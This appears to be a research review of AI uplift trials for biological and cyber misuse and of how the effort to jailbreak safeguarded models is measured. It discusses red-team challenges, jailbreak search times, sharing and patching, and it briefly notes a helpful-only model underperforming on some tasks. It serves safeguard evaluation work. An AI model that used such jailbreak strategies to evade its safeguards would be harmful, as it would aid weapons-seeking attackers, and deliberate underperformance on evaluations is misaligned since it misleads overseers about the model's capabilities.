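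On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virology, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it. On a similar test about human pathogens, the scores were 10% and 41%. Scores without AI were low partly because participants got no credit for a question unless they picked out every true statement in a list. The AI group also did better on a more lenient score based on how far each answer was from the correct one, so strict marking does not explain the whole difference.

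Novices with AI outscored specialists on three of the four benchmarks for which Zhang and colleagues had specialists' scores. The specialists worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Their scores are a fair indication of what a specialist knows or can quickly look up, but a weaker indication of what one could work out in a day.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On a molecular biology benchmark, they scored 49% and assisted novices scored 25%. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, assisted novices scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%, so the novices sometimes contributed something of their own. About 83% of participants with AI tried to verify what the models told them, and those who deferred to the models more tended to score higher.

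Only one benchmark, the long virology problem, showed no uplift. The control group scored 58% and the AI group 53%. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because both groups had the published paper for the problem. If so, much of AI's advantage elsewhere came from finding relevant information rather than using it. The evidence is weak, though, because some models refused to help with this task and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

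These participants used models with their ordinary safeguards, so a helpful-only model might have produced somewhat more uplift, though most participants gave no sign that the safeguards hindered them.

### A pilot at Los Alamos

A smaller laboratory study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), tested whether practical uplift can be measured at all. Its participants were ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, who had never worked in a biology laboratory. They had about three days to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five had internet access, and the other five had internet access and ChatGPT o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI.

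On the first attempt, three of the five participants with ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four had finished with ChatGPT and three without. A laboratory test confirmed the protein in samples from three people in the ChatGPT group and two in the other. If ChatGPT made no difference, chance would still produce a lead of four to three or larger in half of such trials. Experts had also helped participants who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap between the groups' results.

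Romero-Severson and colleagues don't claim statistical significance. They argue that uplift studies should focus on how AI helps or hinders people, because participants and circumstances vary too much for a simple test. In early sessions, for instance, a version of ChatGPT that worked with video and speech repeatedly told people to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. The later version avoided this problem, but its long answers slowed people down. Observations like these can explain why people failed, which a success rate can't, but developers can't use them to measure how much risk a model adds.

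### Developers' trials with specialists

Developers mostly test whether AI improves a written plan. In a comparison of seven AI companies, Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial, although OpenAI had run its own in 2024. Anthropic gave two groups up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed.

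Each group had only 8 to 10 people, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded their plans. According to Zhang and colleagues, the trials found notable uplift and contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safety measures. Gryphon Scientific, which Deloitte acquired in 2024, was also involved in the RAND and OpenAI trials. Much of the evidence from written plans therefore depends on one group of assessors, and any bias in how they judge whether a plan is workable could affect several results.

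More recent trials have used specialists. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which reports the model's safety tests, includes a virology uplift trial. Biologists with doctorates planned the reconstruction of a virus, and scored 1.97 times as high with the model as with internet access alone.

In the same kind of trial with Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model from 2026, specialists scored an average of 0.64 with the model and 0.37 with the internet alone. The ratio, 1.73, is lower than for the older model, but this does not mean that Mythos Preview helped less, because the ratio cannot exceed 2.7 when the control group scores 0.37 out of 1.

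Trials can also count the serious mistakes in a plan. *Section 2*, an online digest of the part of the Mythos Preview card on dangerous capabilities, reports that plans specialists made with Mythos Preview had an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 5.6 with Opus 4.5 and 6.6 with Opus 4.6. The newest model, Mythos Preview, helped most by this measure, but Opus 4.6 did worse than the older Opus 4.5. Small trials can easily produce that kind of reversal by chance.

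Nobody in the virology trial produced a complete protocol. In a separate trial about catastrophic scenarios, assessors judged no plan to be both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. A protocol can score highly and still fail completely, since one critical mistake may ruin it even if the rest is correct. So a score ratio of 1.97 does not mean that specialists became 1.97 times as likely to succeed, and it cannot be used directly to calculate expected harm.

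In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic judges that the model gives limited uplift to people who otherwise could not develop chemical or biological weapons. The company is uncertain how much the model might speed up people who already have expertise.

### A trial of cyber uplift

Novices with AI might do as well at cyberattacks as they did at the biology questions, because cyberattacks need no laboratory skills. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* tested how much AI helps less skilled attackers, in a randomised trial for the UK's AI Security Institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted cybersecurity challenges.

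Participants generally struggled even with AI. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a follow-up by Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), describes the uplift as statistically insignificant and reports that participants almost never solved the harder challenges. With so few successes, a real effect could easily go undetected, as in the laboratory.

The follow-up compared people with AI agents, systems that carry out many steps by themselves. Sperisen and colleagues concluded that the AI of April 2026 makes offensive cyber capabilities much more widely available than the language models of 2025 did, even to people without special expertise. If an agent carries out most of the steps, the user's skill matters much less. A trial in which people ask a chatbot for advice and follow it themselves could greatly understate what a novice can achieve with an agent.

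### Why the results diverge

Participants in the two main biology trials used models of the same generation, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so the age of the models can't explain why the results differ. It may well explain why the 2024 trials found less uplift than later ones, and the follow-up on cyber agents suggests that results from 2025 are also out of date for some tasks.

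Hong and colleagues put more weight on the gap between knowing what to do and being able to do it. Benchmarks test knowledge with questions that specialists wrote in technical language, whereas novices in a laboratory must work out what to ask and then perform the steps by hand. The popularity of YouTube fits this explanation, since a technique is easier to copy from a video than from text.

But manual skill doesn't fully explain these results. Cell culture depends heavily on technique, yet it was the task where AI gave the clearest advantage. Molecular cloning involved more work on paper, but the models' wrong answers held people back. The cyber trial involved no manual work and still found no significant uplift.

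Another difference is that a benchmark scores each answer separately, while a long project may fail because of one error. When participants in the trial by Zhang and colleagues said they were completely confident, those with AI were right about 45% of the time and those without it about 35%. Suppose a project needs five such answers, each independently right or wrong, with no retries. The chance of success would be 1.8% with AI and 0.5% without it. AI would more than triple the chance, but in two groups of 75 people, about one person with AI would succeed and probably nobody without it. Real projects allow retries, as the laboratory trial did, so the example exaggerates the problem. But it shows how AI could improve individual answers a great deal without changing the outcome of a small trial.

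Novices also have trouble knowing when to trust a model. Those who deferred to AI did better on benchmarks because the models were often right. In the laboratory, people who followed a model's advice on cloning could lose days to a wrong sequence. A specialist is more likely to notice such a mistake, which may be one reason specialists' plans improved so much. But no published comparison isolates this effect, because the trials with specialists used different tasks, models and scoring from those with novices.

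### Novices or experts?

Most trials measure novices because people fear that AI will let an untrained person do what once took years of study. Some biosecurity researchers and commentators think this is the wrong group to watch, because people with training can already ask good questions and catch errors, so they will benefit from a better model first. By the time a trial finds that novices can complete dangerous work, people with partial training may have had useful help for years. A developer who restricts a model only when novices succeed would then act too late.

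The history of biological attacks gives this argument some support. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees in science, and US investigators concluded that a government biodefence scientist sent the anthrax letters of 2001. But these cases are few, and they come from a time when novices had no AI to help them, so they may show only that novices failed without that help.

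The main argument for studying novices is that there are so many of them. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people have the skills and access to materials needed to make a dangerous pathogen. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million would try to cause a pandemic, whatever their training. We would then expect 8,000 would-be attackers among 8 billion people, but only 0.03 among the 30,000 experts. AI that raised each novice's chance of success by one in a million would therefore add about as many expected successes as AI that raised each expert's chance by 27 percentage points.

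That calculation assumes that experts and novices are equally likely to want to cause harm, and that everyone who wants to would act on it. It is a good reason to worry about novices, but it also means that a null result from a novice trial is not reassuring. If an increase of one in a million is enough to matter, no trial with 153 people, or even 153,000, could detect it.

A second argument against concentrating on experts is that those who could already carry out the attack have little uplift to gain, however useful they find AI. The people who gain most may be between novices and experts, such as a biology graduate who can do most of the work but lacks one or two skills. Neither of the laboratory trials studied such people, because both recruited novices.

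Measuring that group would be difficult because people with the same degree may have very different skills, and random assignment balances such differences well only in large samples. Having each person work both with and without AI, as in part of the computer-based trial, would reduce the problem, but researchers would need pairs of equally hard tasks.

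## Can a trial measure the effect of the safeguard itself?

A trial that compares a helpful-only model with internet search measures how much help a safeguard needs to block. It can't measure how much the safeguard actually blocks, because nobody in the trial uses the safeguarded model. In the earlier example, such a trial would find the success rates for internet search (5 per 100 attempts) and the helpful-only model (15 per 100), but not for the safeguarded model (7 per 100).

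Finding the 7 requires a third group that uses the safeguarded model. The helpful-only group's lead over the control group is the uplift that the safeguard has to remove, and any lead the safeguarded group has over the control group is the uplift that remains. Researchers still need the helpful-only group because, without it, if the safeguarded group did no better than the control group, they couldn't tell whether the safeguard had worked or the model had little help to give in the first place.

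### Anthropic's three-group trial

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a small trial with all three groups. AI Safety Level 3 is the company's name for the stricter protections it applies to models that might significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction.

The 24 participants had backgrounds in science or engineering but no experience in biology. They spent up to 16 hours writing a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus, and biosecurity specialists scored the plans against a rubric written in advance. Eight participants had only internet search, eight had a helpful-only model, and eight had a safeguarded model with a tool that applied an expert red-teamer's jailbreak for them.

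The trial therefore tested what happens after somebody gets past the safeguards. A jailbroken model can still give vaguer or less accurate answers than a helpful-only model. Anthropic reasoned that if this jailbreak failed to elicit the important details, the safeguarded group would do noticeably worse than the helpful-only group.

The helpful-only group scored significantly higher than both other groups, and the safeguarded group did not differ significantly from the control group. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak greatly reduces the model's usefulness, and warned readers not to assume the same of other jailbreaks.

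Participants in the safeguarded group had three days instead of two because of early technical problems with the models and the tool. This could bias the result in either direction. If the extra day more than made up for the lost time, the group had an advantage and still did no better than people with a search engine, which strengthens Anthropic's conclusion. If the problems disrupted people's work, some of their poor performance was not due to the safeguards. Anthropic did confirm that participants could get virology answers through the tool, and it helped those who reported errors.

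### What eight people per group can show

The helpful-only group did significantly better than the safeguarded group, which is direct evidence that the jailbroken model gave less help than the helpful-only model. The safeguarded group performed similarly to the control group, but this is much weaker evidence that the jailbroken model gave no help.

With eight people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two average scores extends this far on either side of the observed difference:

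2.145 × s × √(1/8 + 1/8) ≈ 1.07 × s

Here s is the standard deviation of scores within a group, which measures how much individuals differ. The multiplier is 2.145 rather than the usual 1.96 because the researchers estimate s from only 16 people.

So even if the two groups had identical averages, the true advantage from the jailbroken model could be as large as 1.07 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal distribution, that would put the average person with the jailbroken model ahead of about 86% of people with internet search alone. Social scientists usually call 0.8 standard deviations a large effect, and a trial of this size would detect a true effect that large only about a third of the time.

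The uncertainty also affects the estimated share of uplift removed. Suppose the helpful-only group scored two standard deviations above both other groups. The best estimate would be that none of the uplift remained, but the 95% interval would still include about 45% of it remaining. Anthropic's result rules out a jailbreak that preserves all of the uplift, but not one that preserves much of it.

### One jailbreak, already found

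Another part of Anthropic's report suggests that jailbreaks vary in how much help they preserve. In a public challenge against an earlier set of classifiers, red-teamers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic scored the successful answers by how many of the details in a helpful-only model's answers they contained. The jailbroken answers averaged 4.8 across the eight questions and the helpful-only answers averaged 7.0, so the jailbroken answers kept about 69% of the detail. This ranged from 59% to 109% on individual questions, so on one question the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher than the helpful-only ones.

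These figures probably understate what a persistent attacker could get. Anthropic points out that red-teamers moved on to the next question once they had a passing score, so they had no reason to look for more detail. However, the averages leave out every answer that failed to pass.

Jailbroken answers kept two thirds of the detail in one test and produced no visible uplift in another. The two tests used different classifiers, subjects and jailbreaks, which may be enough to explain the difference. Losing a third of the details could also reduce uplift by far more than a third, since one gap can ruin a plan. Or the uplift trial may have been too small to detect the uplift that remained. Anthropic acknowledges that it is often unclear whether a jailbreak's effect on the quality of answers is minor, and calls for more research on how jailbreaks affect uplift.

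Giving participants the jailbreak also meant that they didn't have to find one. In the public challenge, the four people who answered all eight questions needed about 50 hours on average, roughly three times the 16 hours that trial participants had for the whole task. Most novices would presumably not have found a jailbreak in that time. In this respect the trial was a hard test of the safeguards, and a safeguarded group without the jailbreak would probably have got even less help. But the trial had no such group, so it did not measure how many people would have got past the safeguards, how long they would have taken or how many would have given up.

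The outcome was also a written plan, which has the limits already described. A safeguard might remove the details that specialists reward in a plan but leave some practical advice that matters more in a laboratory, or the reverse.

### What an equivalence test would need

To show that little uplift remains, researchers would need an equivalence test whose margin is the largest remaining uplift they would accept. Only the upper side matters here, since nobody objects if a safeguarded model leaves attackers worse off than a search engine would. If the true remaining uplift is zero, the number of people per group for 80% power is roughly:

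n = 2 × (1.64 + 0.84)² ÷ margin² ≈ 12.3 ÷ margin²

with the margin in standard deviations. A margin of half a standard deviation takes about 50 people per group, and a quarter takes about 200. With eight per group, researchers could expect to rule out only a remaining uplift of about 1.3 standard deviations or more.

Safeguards are rarely perfect, and a trial needs many more participants if the safeguard leaves a small uplift. If the true remaining uplift is 0.2 standard deviations and the margin is 0.5, researchers have to distinguish two values only 0.3 apart, which takes about 137 people per group.

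Choosing the margin is harder than the arithmetic, because a standard deviation of plan scores doesn't measure harm. Researchers could set the margin at a fraction of the helpful-only group's lead, say a quarter. That would support a claim about the share of uplift removed, but a quarter of a very large uplift could still be dangerous. They could instead ask specialists, before they see any results, how many rubric points separate a trivial improvement from a worrying one. Either way, the conclusion would apply only to the jailbreak tested. Since attackers will use the best jailbreak they can get, researchers should test the strongest one they know of.

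### Trials with no helpful-only group

Unlike the usual trial, the computer-based trial by Zhang and colleagues tested models with their ordinary safeguards. It measured the uplift that remained, but without a helpful-only group it could not show how much the safeguards had removed.

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless infer that current safeguards barely reduce misuse. They report that 89.6% of participants with AI had little difficulty obtaining information with both legitimate and harmful uses, but this figure is weaker evidence than it appears.

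After each task, participants wrote at least a paragraph of reflections, which a language model then labelled. It applied the label "jailbreak difficulty" to 10.4% of participants with AI, and the 89.6% figure covers the rest of that group. The suggested topics included times when the AI was unhelpful or frustrating, but not safeguards or refusals. A participant who met several refusals but wrote about something else therefore counts as having had little difficulty, as does one who never asked for anything a safeguard would block.

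The labels also look unreliable. A separate label for model refusals appears for 24.7% of participants with AI and 22.1% of those without it, who had no model to refuse them. Ten participants alternated between the two conditions, so a few may have been recalling earlier tasks. The published percentages for the AI group all correspond to fractions of 77, but only 57 people took part, so the analysis seems to have counted some people more than once.

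When Zhang and colleagues gave the long virology problem to four models working alone, two refused most or all of the requests. That problem was closer to dangerous work than most of the benchmark questions. The safeguards may have been loose on general biology, where developers want to help students and researchers, and much tighter on the most dangerous requests.

Participants met more friction in RAND's trial of cyberattack skills. Half of those with AI met refusals, and 40% of these (about one in five of the AI group) needed three or more follow-ups, which made them less efficient. Comparing the people who met refusals with those who didn't would mislead, because people who get further into an attack probably ask for more sensitive help and meet more refusals. Refusals could then correlate with success. Only random assignment to a version with or without safeguards would separate the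 effect of refusals from that of participants' progress.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest that plausible but wrong answers may work better than refusals, because a refusal tells a determined user to look elsewhere. They did not assign anyone to receive such answers, so this remains a hypothesis, though one that a third or fourth group could test. (Misleading answers would also do more damage than refusals to a legitimate researcher who received one by mistake.)

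### Later comparisons

Published comparisons of people using safeguarded and unsafeguarded versions of the same model are still rare. Anthropic used a helpful-only version for its uplift trials of Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. The chemical trial compared seven chemists who had the model with three who had only internet access. With groups that small, the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.6 standard deviations on either side of the observed difference. Anthropic also noticed that the helpful-only version still considered refusing, or underperformed, on a small fraction of harmful or dual-use biology tasks. Anthropic doubts that this affected its conclusions, but such behavior makes the uplift that a safeguard has to remove look smaller than it is.

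Testing a model's answers is much cheaper than running a trial with people. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) compared several filters added on top of commercial models, using pairs of biology questions, one harmless and one sensitive. A good safeguard should intervene more often on the sensitive questions, and the gap between the two intervention rates measures how well it distinguishes them from the harmless ones.

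Two of the six combinations of model and filter passed the preset test, but the filters did not help them pass. Both used Claude Opus, whose own refusals already produced a gap of 55.3 percentage points. One filter reduced the gap by 4.3 points and the other left it unchanged. The gap remained on 104 new pairs of questions, but the results did not show that either combination kept interventions on harmless questions below the 20% limit.

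Mahato claims no finding about human ability or biological risk. The study could not establish how much sensitive information remained in the delivered answers, because none of the automated graders passed the checks set for them. Its lesson for trials is that a trial with only one safeguarded group measures the combined effect of all the layers of protection. A developer who wants to know whether one layer is worth using has to give some participants a version without it.

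### Several strengths of safeguard

A larger trial could assign each person to one of four versions of the same model: one with no safeguards, one with refusal training, one that adds classifiers, and one that also suspends accounts. A steady fall in uplift from one version to the next would be better evidence that the safeguards caused it than a difference between two groups, which a technical fault in one group could also produce. But with 50 people in each of these four groups and a control group, the trial would need 250 participants, compared with 153 in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues.

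Developers already make some of the model versions that such a trial would need. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two forms of one model with different levels of safeguards. Researchers would still have to decide what counts as the safeguarded product. When a request triggered the classifiers of the earlier Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's apps passed it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, while its API blocked the request by default. App users might therefore keep some uplift that API users would lose.

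Each group should also do a legitimate task. A safeguard that refused every request would remove all the uplift in a misuse trial, and only the legitimate task would show how much help legitimate users had lost.

### Letting participants find their own way, or quit

The other improvement would be to give the safeguarded group no jailbreak and let its members decide how long to keep trying. Researchers could have a classifier block a harmless topic that the task depends on, to avoid training people to defeat real protections. They would record when each person got an answer, turned to other sources or gave up. Romero-Severson and colleagues identified several points in their laboratory pilot where controls on the exchange between person and model might limit misuse and still allow beneficial use.

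The measured effect of a safeguard can change greatly depending on whether participants are given a jailbreak or have to find one themselves. Suppose that 10% of people succeed with internet search, 30% with a helpful-only model, and 25% with a jailbreak of the safeguarded model. In a trial that hands out the jailbreak, the safeguard would remove a quarter of the uplift. Suppose instead that participants have to find the jailbreak themselves, that only one in five does, and that 8% of the others succeed because they lost time searching for it. Overall success is then 11.4% (0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 8%), and the same safeguard removes 93% of the uplift.

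The 11.4% must include everyone in the group, not only those who got past the safeguard, for the same reason that a trial must count its dropouts.

How participants are paid would also affect the result. Those on an hourly wage may keep trying long after an impatient attacker would have stopped, while those who get a flat fee whenever they leave may quit sooner than a committed attacker would. Researchers could vary the reward for success and see how persistence changes.

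Both percentages in the example could be correct at different times, because the 93% applies only while each person has to find a jailbreak alone. Once somebody publishes one, the 25% is closer to the truth until the developer fixes the weakness. Anthropic expected highly effective universal jailbreaks to be publicly available on no more than one day in every five to ten, and argued that this limit would protect against most attackers because they need guidance over weeks or months. It acknowledged that some might get a usable plan quickly and carry it out without further help, so one day of access could be enough for them.

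## How is the effort of getting past a safeguard measured?

Anthropic's three-group trial gave participants a jailbreak, so it could not measure how long they would have needed to find one. Developers measure that time separately, in a safeguard evaluation. They ask a red team to get the safeguarded model to answer a list of harmful requests, and they record how long each person takes.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published general guidance for these tests, *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, in February 2025. The institute asks developers to state what their safeguards must prevent and which attackers they have in mind, describe the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular retests, and then decide whether all this is enough. It also wants outsiders to gather or check the evidence, which can take many forms. Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at AISI, base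 their argument on one measure, evasion cost, which is the time an actor must spend to get a given number of harmful requests answered.

### From a list of requests to a curve

Specialists in the harm first write a set of requests that represents what an attacker would need to ask. When there are too many routes to the harm for a list to cover, Clymer and colleagues suggest choosing tasks that should be especially easy to get help with, such as those that closely resemble legitimate work. If the red team fails on these, it would probably fail on the rest.

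Red-teamers may word the requests however they like and attempt them in any order, whereas a real attacker needs particular answers at particular stages of a project. Someone who gets the ten easiest answers out of twenty may have nothing usable. Clymer and colleagues accept this bias because it tends to overstate the risk. A developer could instead sort the requests into categories and count only the answers in the category with the fewest.

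The red-teamer submits the useful parts of the model's answers, and a grader compares them with the helpful-only model's answers. A grade of 0 means no help, and 1 means as much help as the helpful-only model gives. A grade of 1 doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because the helpful-only model may be wrong.

The measured effort also depends on how much the red-teamers know about the answers they are looking for. A novice can't easily tell a good answer from a bad one and may lose weeks by acting on a bad one. The most realistic test hides the correct answers and penalises wrong submissions, but it stops working once red-teamers have seen the same requests before or can look the answers up. Clymer and colleagues hide the answers but tell red-teamers the grade of each submission and let them resubmit every five minutes without penalty. The most cautious option is to give red-teamers the correct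 answers at the start. They can then spot mistakes that a novice would miss, so they finish sooner.

In an invented example, three red-teamers each spend 50 hours trying to get a safeguarded model to answer a list of 20 requests. Plotting the number of requests answered against the time spent gives an evasion-cost curve for each person.

| Hours spent | Answered by A | Answered by B | Answered by C |
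|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 25 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 40 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 50 | 16 | 5 | 0 |

A found a universal jailbreak after about 40 hours and then got 14 answers in ten hours. B had to work on every request separately, and C had no success. The average after 50 hours is seven answers, which doesn't describe any of them well. Clymer and colleagues therefore combine the curves into a probability distribution of the time needed for each number of requests, which the developer can use in an uplift model. They also extrapolate the curves beyond the hours tested. This extrapolation is hard to check because B's first 50 hours don't show whether B would find a universal jailbreak in the next 50.

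### Bans and patches

Clymer and colleagues leave red-teamers' accounts open in the main test, because bans would give them less time to look for jailbreaks and make the results vary more by chance. Instead, red-teamers are told when the system would have banned them, and a time penalty is added to their score. To set the penalty, a separate red team tries to get new accounts despite the identity checks. Red-teamers can't break the law to do this, so experts estimate how much faster a criminal might be. If A triggered four bans and a new account took six hours, 16 answers would take 74 hours rather than 50.

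Patching, or fixing weaknesses as they are discovered, needs a different correction. A red-teamer with a universal jailbreak can work through the whole list in a day, but an attacker needs answers over weeks, and the developer may patch the jailbreak in the meantime. In the test Clymer and colleagues describe, the developer therefore updates its safeguards daily and once more each time a red-teamer gets three requests answered, because its experts judge that a novice can't benefit from more than three answers a day. When jailbreaks are rare, the developer can give several red-teamers variants of the same one, so that the result depends less on luck.

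A test overstates the benefit of patching if the developer fixes every jailbreak the red team submits, because real attackers don't submit theirs. In a more realistic test, the developer would fix only the weaknesses that monitoring, a reward scheme or a public report would have revealed.

Anthropic tested patching by splitting about 16,000 prompts from a previous red-teaming exercise into an earlier and a later half. After it trained classifiers on variations of the earlier prompts, the success rate of the later ones fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took an hour or two, although deployment could take days. Patching also raised the false alarm rate on one set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

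The twentyfold drop shows that a patch can stop attacks related to those it was trained on. But red-teamers wrote all the prompts before the patch existed, so they weren't trying to get around it. The experiment therefore can't show how many hours a patch would add to a new search for a working attack.

### Anthropic's public challenge

The best-documented measurement of effort comes from Anthropic's public challenge on chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first of its eight questions, four got past them on all eight. Anthropic estimates that each of the four needed at least 33 hours and that they averaged 50 hours.

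These hours depend on what counted as a passing answer. As the previous section described, passing answers usually had less detail than a helpful-only model's. The pass mark varied from 42% to 91% of the helpful-only model's average score. On six of the eight questions, the average passing answer scored within 0.2 points of the pass mark, which fits Anthropic's explanation that people moved on as soon as they had passed. With a higher pass mark, they would have produced fuller answers and taken longer, or failed.

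A grader also scored participants' answers against a rubric, which is help that an attacker would lack. On the sixth question, people needed at least 40 rounds of this feedback. Even those who already had seven answers spent at least three more hours on the last one. The four had found an approach that worked across the whole list, but applying it still took skill and repeated correction. Clymer and colleagues set a much higher standard, reserving the term "universal jailbreak" for something that works automatically or that anyone could apply.

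The classifiers that Anthropic later deployed were smaller and designed to raise fewer false alarms, so they may have been easier to evade than those in the challenge. To compare versions, Anthropic replayed recorded attacks that had extracted at least half the detail of a helpful-only model's answer. A system that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming blocked 93.1% of them, and the version being prepared for release blocked 98.3%. These results are reassuring about old attacks, but they don't measure how long it would take to find a new one, because a blocked attacker can keep trying.

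### Why 50 hours is too low for a typical person

The 50-hour average covers only the people who finished. The other 335 also spent time on the challenge and would have needed more to finish, but how much more is unknown. Leaving them out probably makes the average an underestimate of how long the challenge takes.

A simple correction counts everyone's hours. If each person has the same constant chance of success in every hour of searching, search times follow an exponential distribution, and the best estimate of the average is:

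average time to succeed = total hours spent by everyone ÷ number of people who succeeded

If the other 335 each spent ten hours before they stopped, the total is 3,550 hours (335 × 10 + 4 × 50), and the estimated average is about 890 hours. If they each spent 47 hours, the estimated average is about 4,000 hours, or two years of full-time work. Even this may be too low, because the 339 don't include people who never got past the first question.

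If the 4,000-hour estimate is right, someone who gives up after 50 hours has about a 1.2% chance of success (1 − e^(−50/4,000)). A developer who reported "50 hours" would make the safeguard look far weaker against a lone novice than it is.

A test in which nobody succeeds can still provide evidence about how long a jailbreak takes to find. In an earlier study, Anthropic invited 405 red-teamers, who spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours searching. None found a jailbreak that made the model answer most of the questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. If the chance of success is the same in every hour of searching, an average search time below about 1,000 hours would lead to this result less than 5% of the time. The study is therefore evidence that the average was higher.

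But 3,000 hours among 405 people averages only about seven hours each, and nobody finished the later challenge in less than 33 hours. If success takes a minimum amount of work from one person, hundreds of people can spend thousands of hours in total without anyone doing enough to succeed. Developers should publish how the hours were spread across people, as well as the total.

### One finder can supply everyone

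An attacker can use a jailbreak that somebody else has found and shared. In that case, the time that matters is how long the fastest searcher takes to find one.

Suppose that each searcher needs 4,000 hours on average and that times are exponentially distributed. The probability that one person is still searching after t hours is e^(−t/4,000). For 1,000 people who search independently, the probability that all of them are still searching is:

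(e^(−t/4,000))^1,000 = e^(−t/4)

The time until the crowd's first success follows an exponential distribution with an average of four hours, though its members still do about 4,000 hours of work between them. The same safeguard could therefore delay a lone attacker by two years but a large online community by only a few hours.

The four-hour figure assumes that times to success follow an exponential distribution and that searchers are independent, and both assumptions are probably wrong. Under an exponential distribution, somebody could succeed in the first minute, but the four finishers in the public challenge all needed at least 33 hours. Adding a minimum of 33 hours while keeping the average at 4,000 raises the expected time to the first success to about 37 hours of work per person, which is still less than a full-time week. Searchers are also not independent. If they all try the same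 published ideas, 1,000 people may achieve little more than 50 would, but if they exchange partial results, they may succeed sooner than the formula predicts.

A method for getting past a safeguard may also be hard to use after its finder shares it. A novice given an approach like those in the public challenge, with its 40 rounds of feedback on one question, might still need many hours to get each answer.

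Sharing can help the developer too. Anthropic argues that an attacker is unlikely to keep a jailbreak private for long, because people who seek rewards or post their finds publicly will probably discover it as well. In the example, if 900 of the 1,000 searchers would report a jailbreak to the developer, there is a 90% chance that the first finder is one of them. The argument works well if there are only a few jailbreaks to find. If there are hundreds, patching the reported one may leave an attacker's jailbreak still working.

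A developer therefore needs to estimate both how long an individual takes to get past the safeguard and how long it will be before someone makes a jailbreak available to others. A test before release can estimate the first, but the second depends on who starts looking for jailbreaks after release. Clymer and colleagues want testing to continue while the model is in use, and they want red-teamers to be free to look for shared jailbreaks and buy them, as an attacker might.

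### Newer figures

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on one model and more than 7 hours on the other, roughly 40 times as long. AISI expects a novice would take far longer.

The factor of 40 arose partly because the 10-minute attack used a weakness that other people had already made public, while the 7-hour attack had to be new. The comparison also measured how readily the models complied, not whether a novice could have used the answers. AISI reports, though, that the universal jailbreaks it finds generally extract information nearly as accurate as a similar model gives without safeguards. This is more worrying than the results of the public challenge, but AISI's experts were aiming for that accuracy, whereas participants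 in the challenge only had to pass.

Effort also varies within a single model depending on the kind of misuse, so a single figure for the whole model would hide these differences. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies described a model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for a narrow group of biological requests and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. He attributed the difference to companies' investment in protecting against particular kinds of misuse.

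The most recent comparison measures effort in money. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, tested four models in July 2026 and reported the results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It ran 1,500 automated or expert-guided attacks built from publicly documented methods against each model, and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the requests in a field. According to the press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and reports the cost for those models as above $14,200.

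That last figure is a limit on what the search could detect, and the true average cost of a jailbreak could be lower. If jailbreaks turned up at a constant rate and cost $4,700 each on average, a $14,200 search would still find none about 5% of the time. FAR.AI cautions that the two models are not certified as secure, that it left out more expensive attacks, and that the prices assume an attacker who has its tools. It also did not measure how useful the answers would be. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, notes more generally that tests of models, safeguards and human uplift support different conclusions, and that none of them directly measures biological risk.

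Human hours are becoming a less complete measure of effort as software takes over the search for jailbreaks. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Evaluators now need to report the computing cost and the number of requests sent, along with the hours of human work.

The figures in this section can't be put on one scale because they use different units, pass marks and kinds of red-teamer. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work. It recommends that developers use a standard form to report how easily people can bypass a safeguard and how well the model performs once they have. It also notes that current evaluations mostly cover safeguards built around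 the model and largely leave out access controls and monitoring after release.

### Do paid red-teamers behave like attackers?

Red-teamers are usually more skilled than the novices they stand in for. Clymer and colleagues want this, because a safeguard that delays an expert for a week should delay most novices for longer. FAR.AI's results suggest how much expertise can matter. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1,000 randomly assembled attacks produced 18 universal jailbreaks, while 500 guided by experts produced 231, about 26 times as many per attack. A novice would presumably do better than random software, so the gap between novices and experts may be smaller. However, nobody knows how to convert expert hours into novice hours, and a developer that multiplies expert hours by a guessed factor loses the caution that was the reason for using experts.

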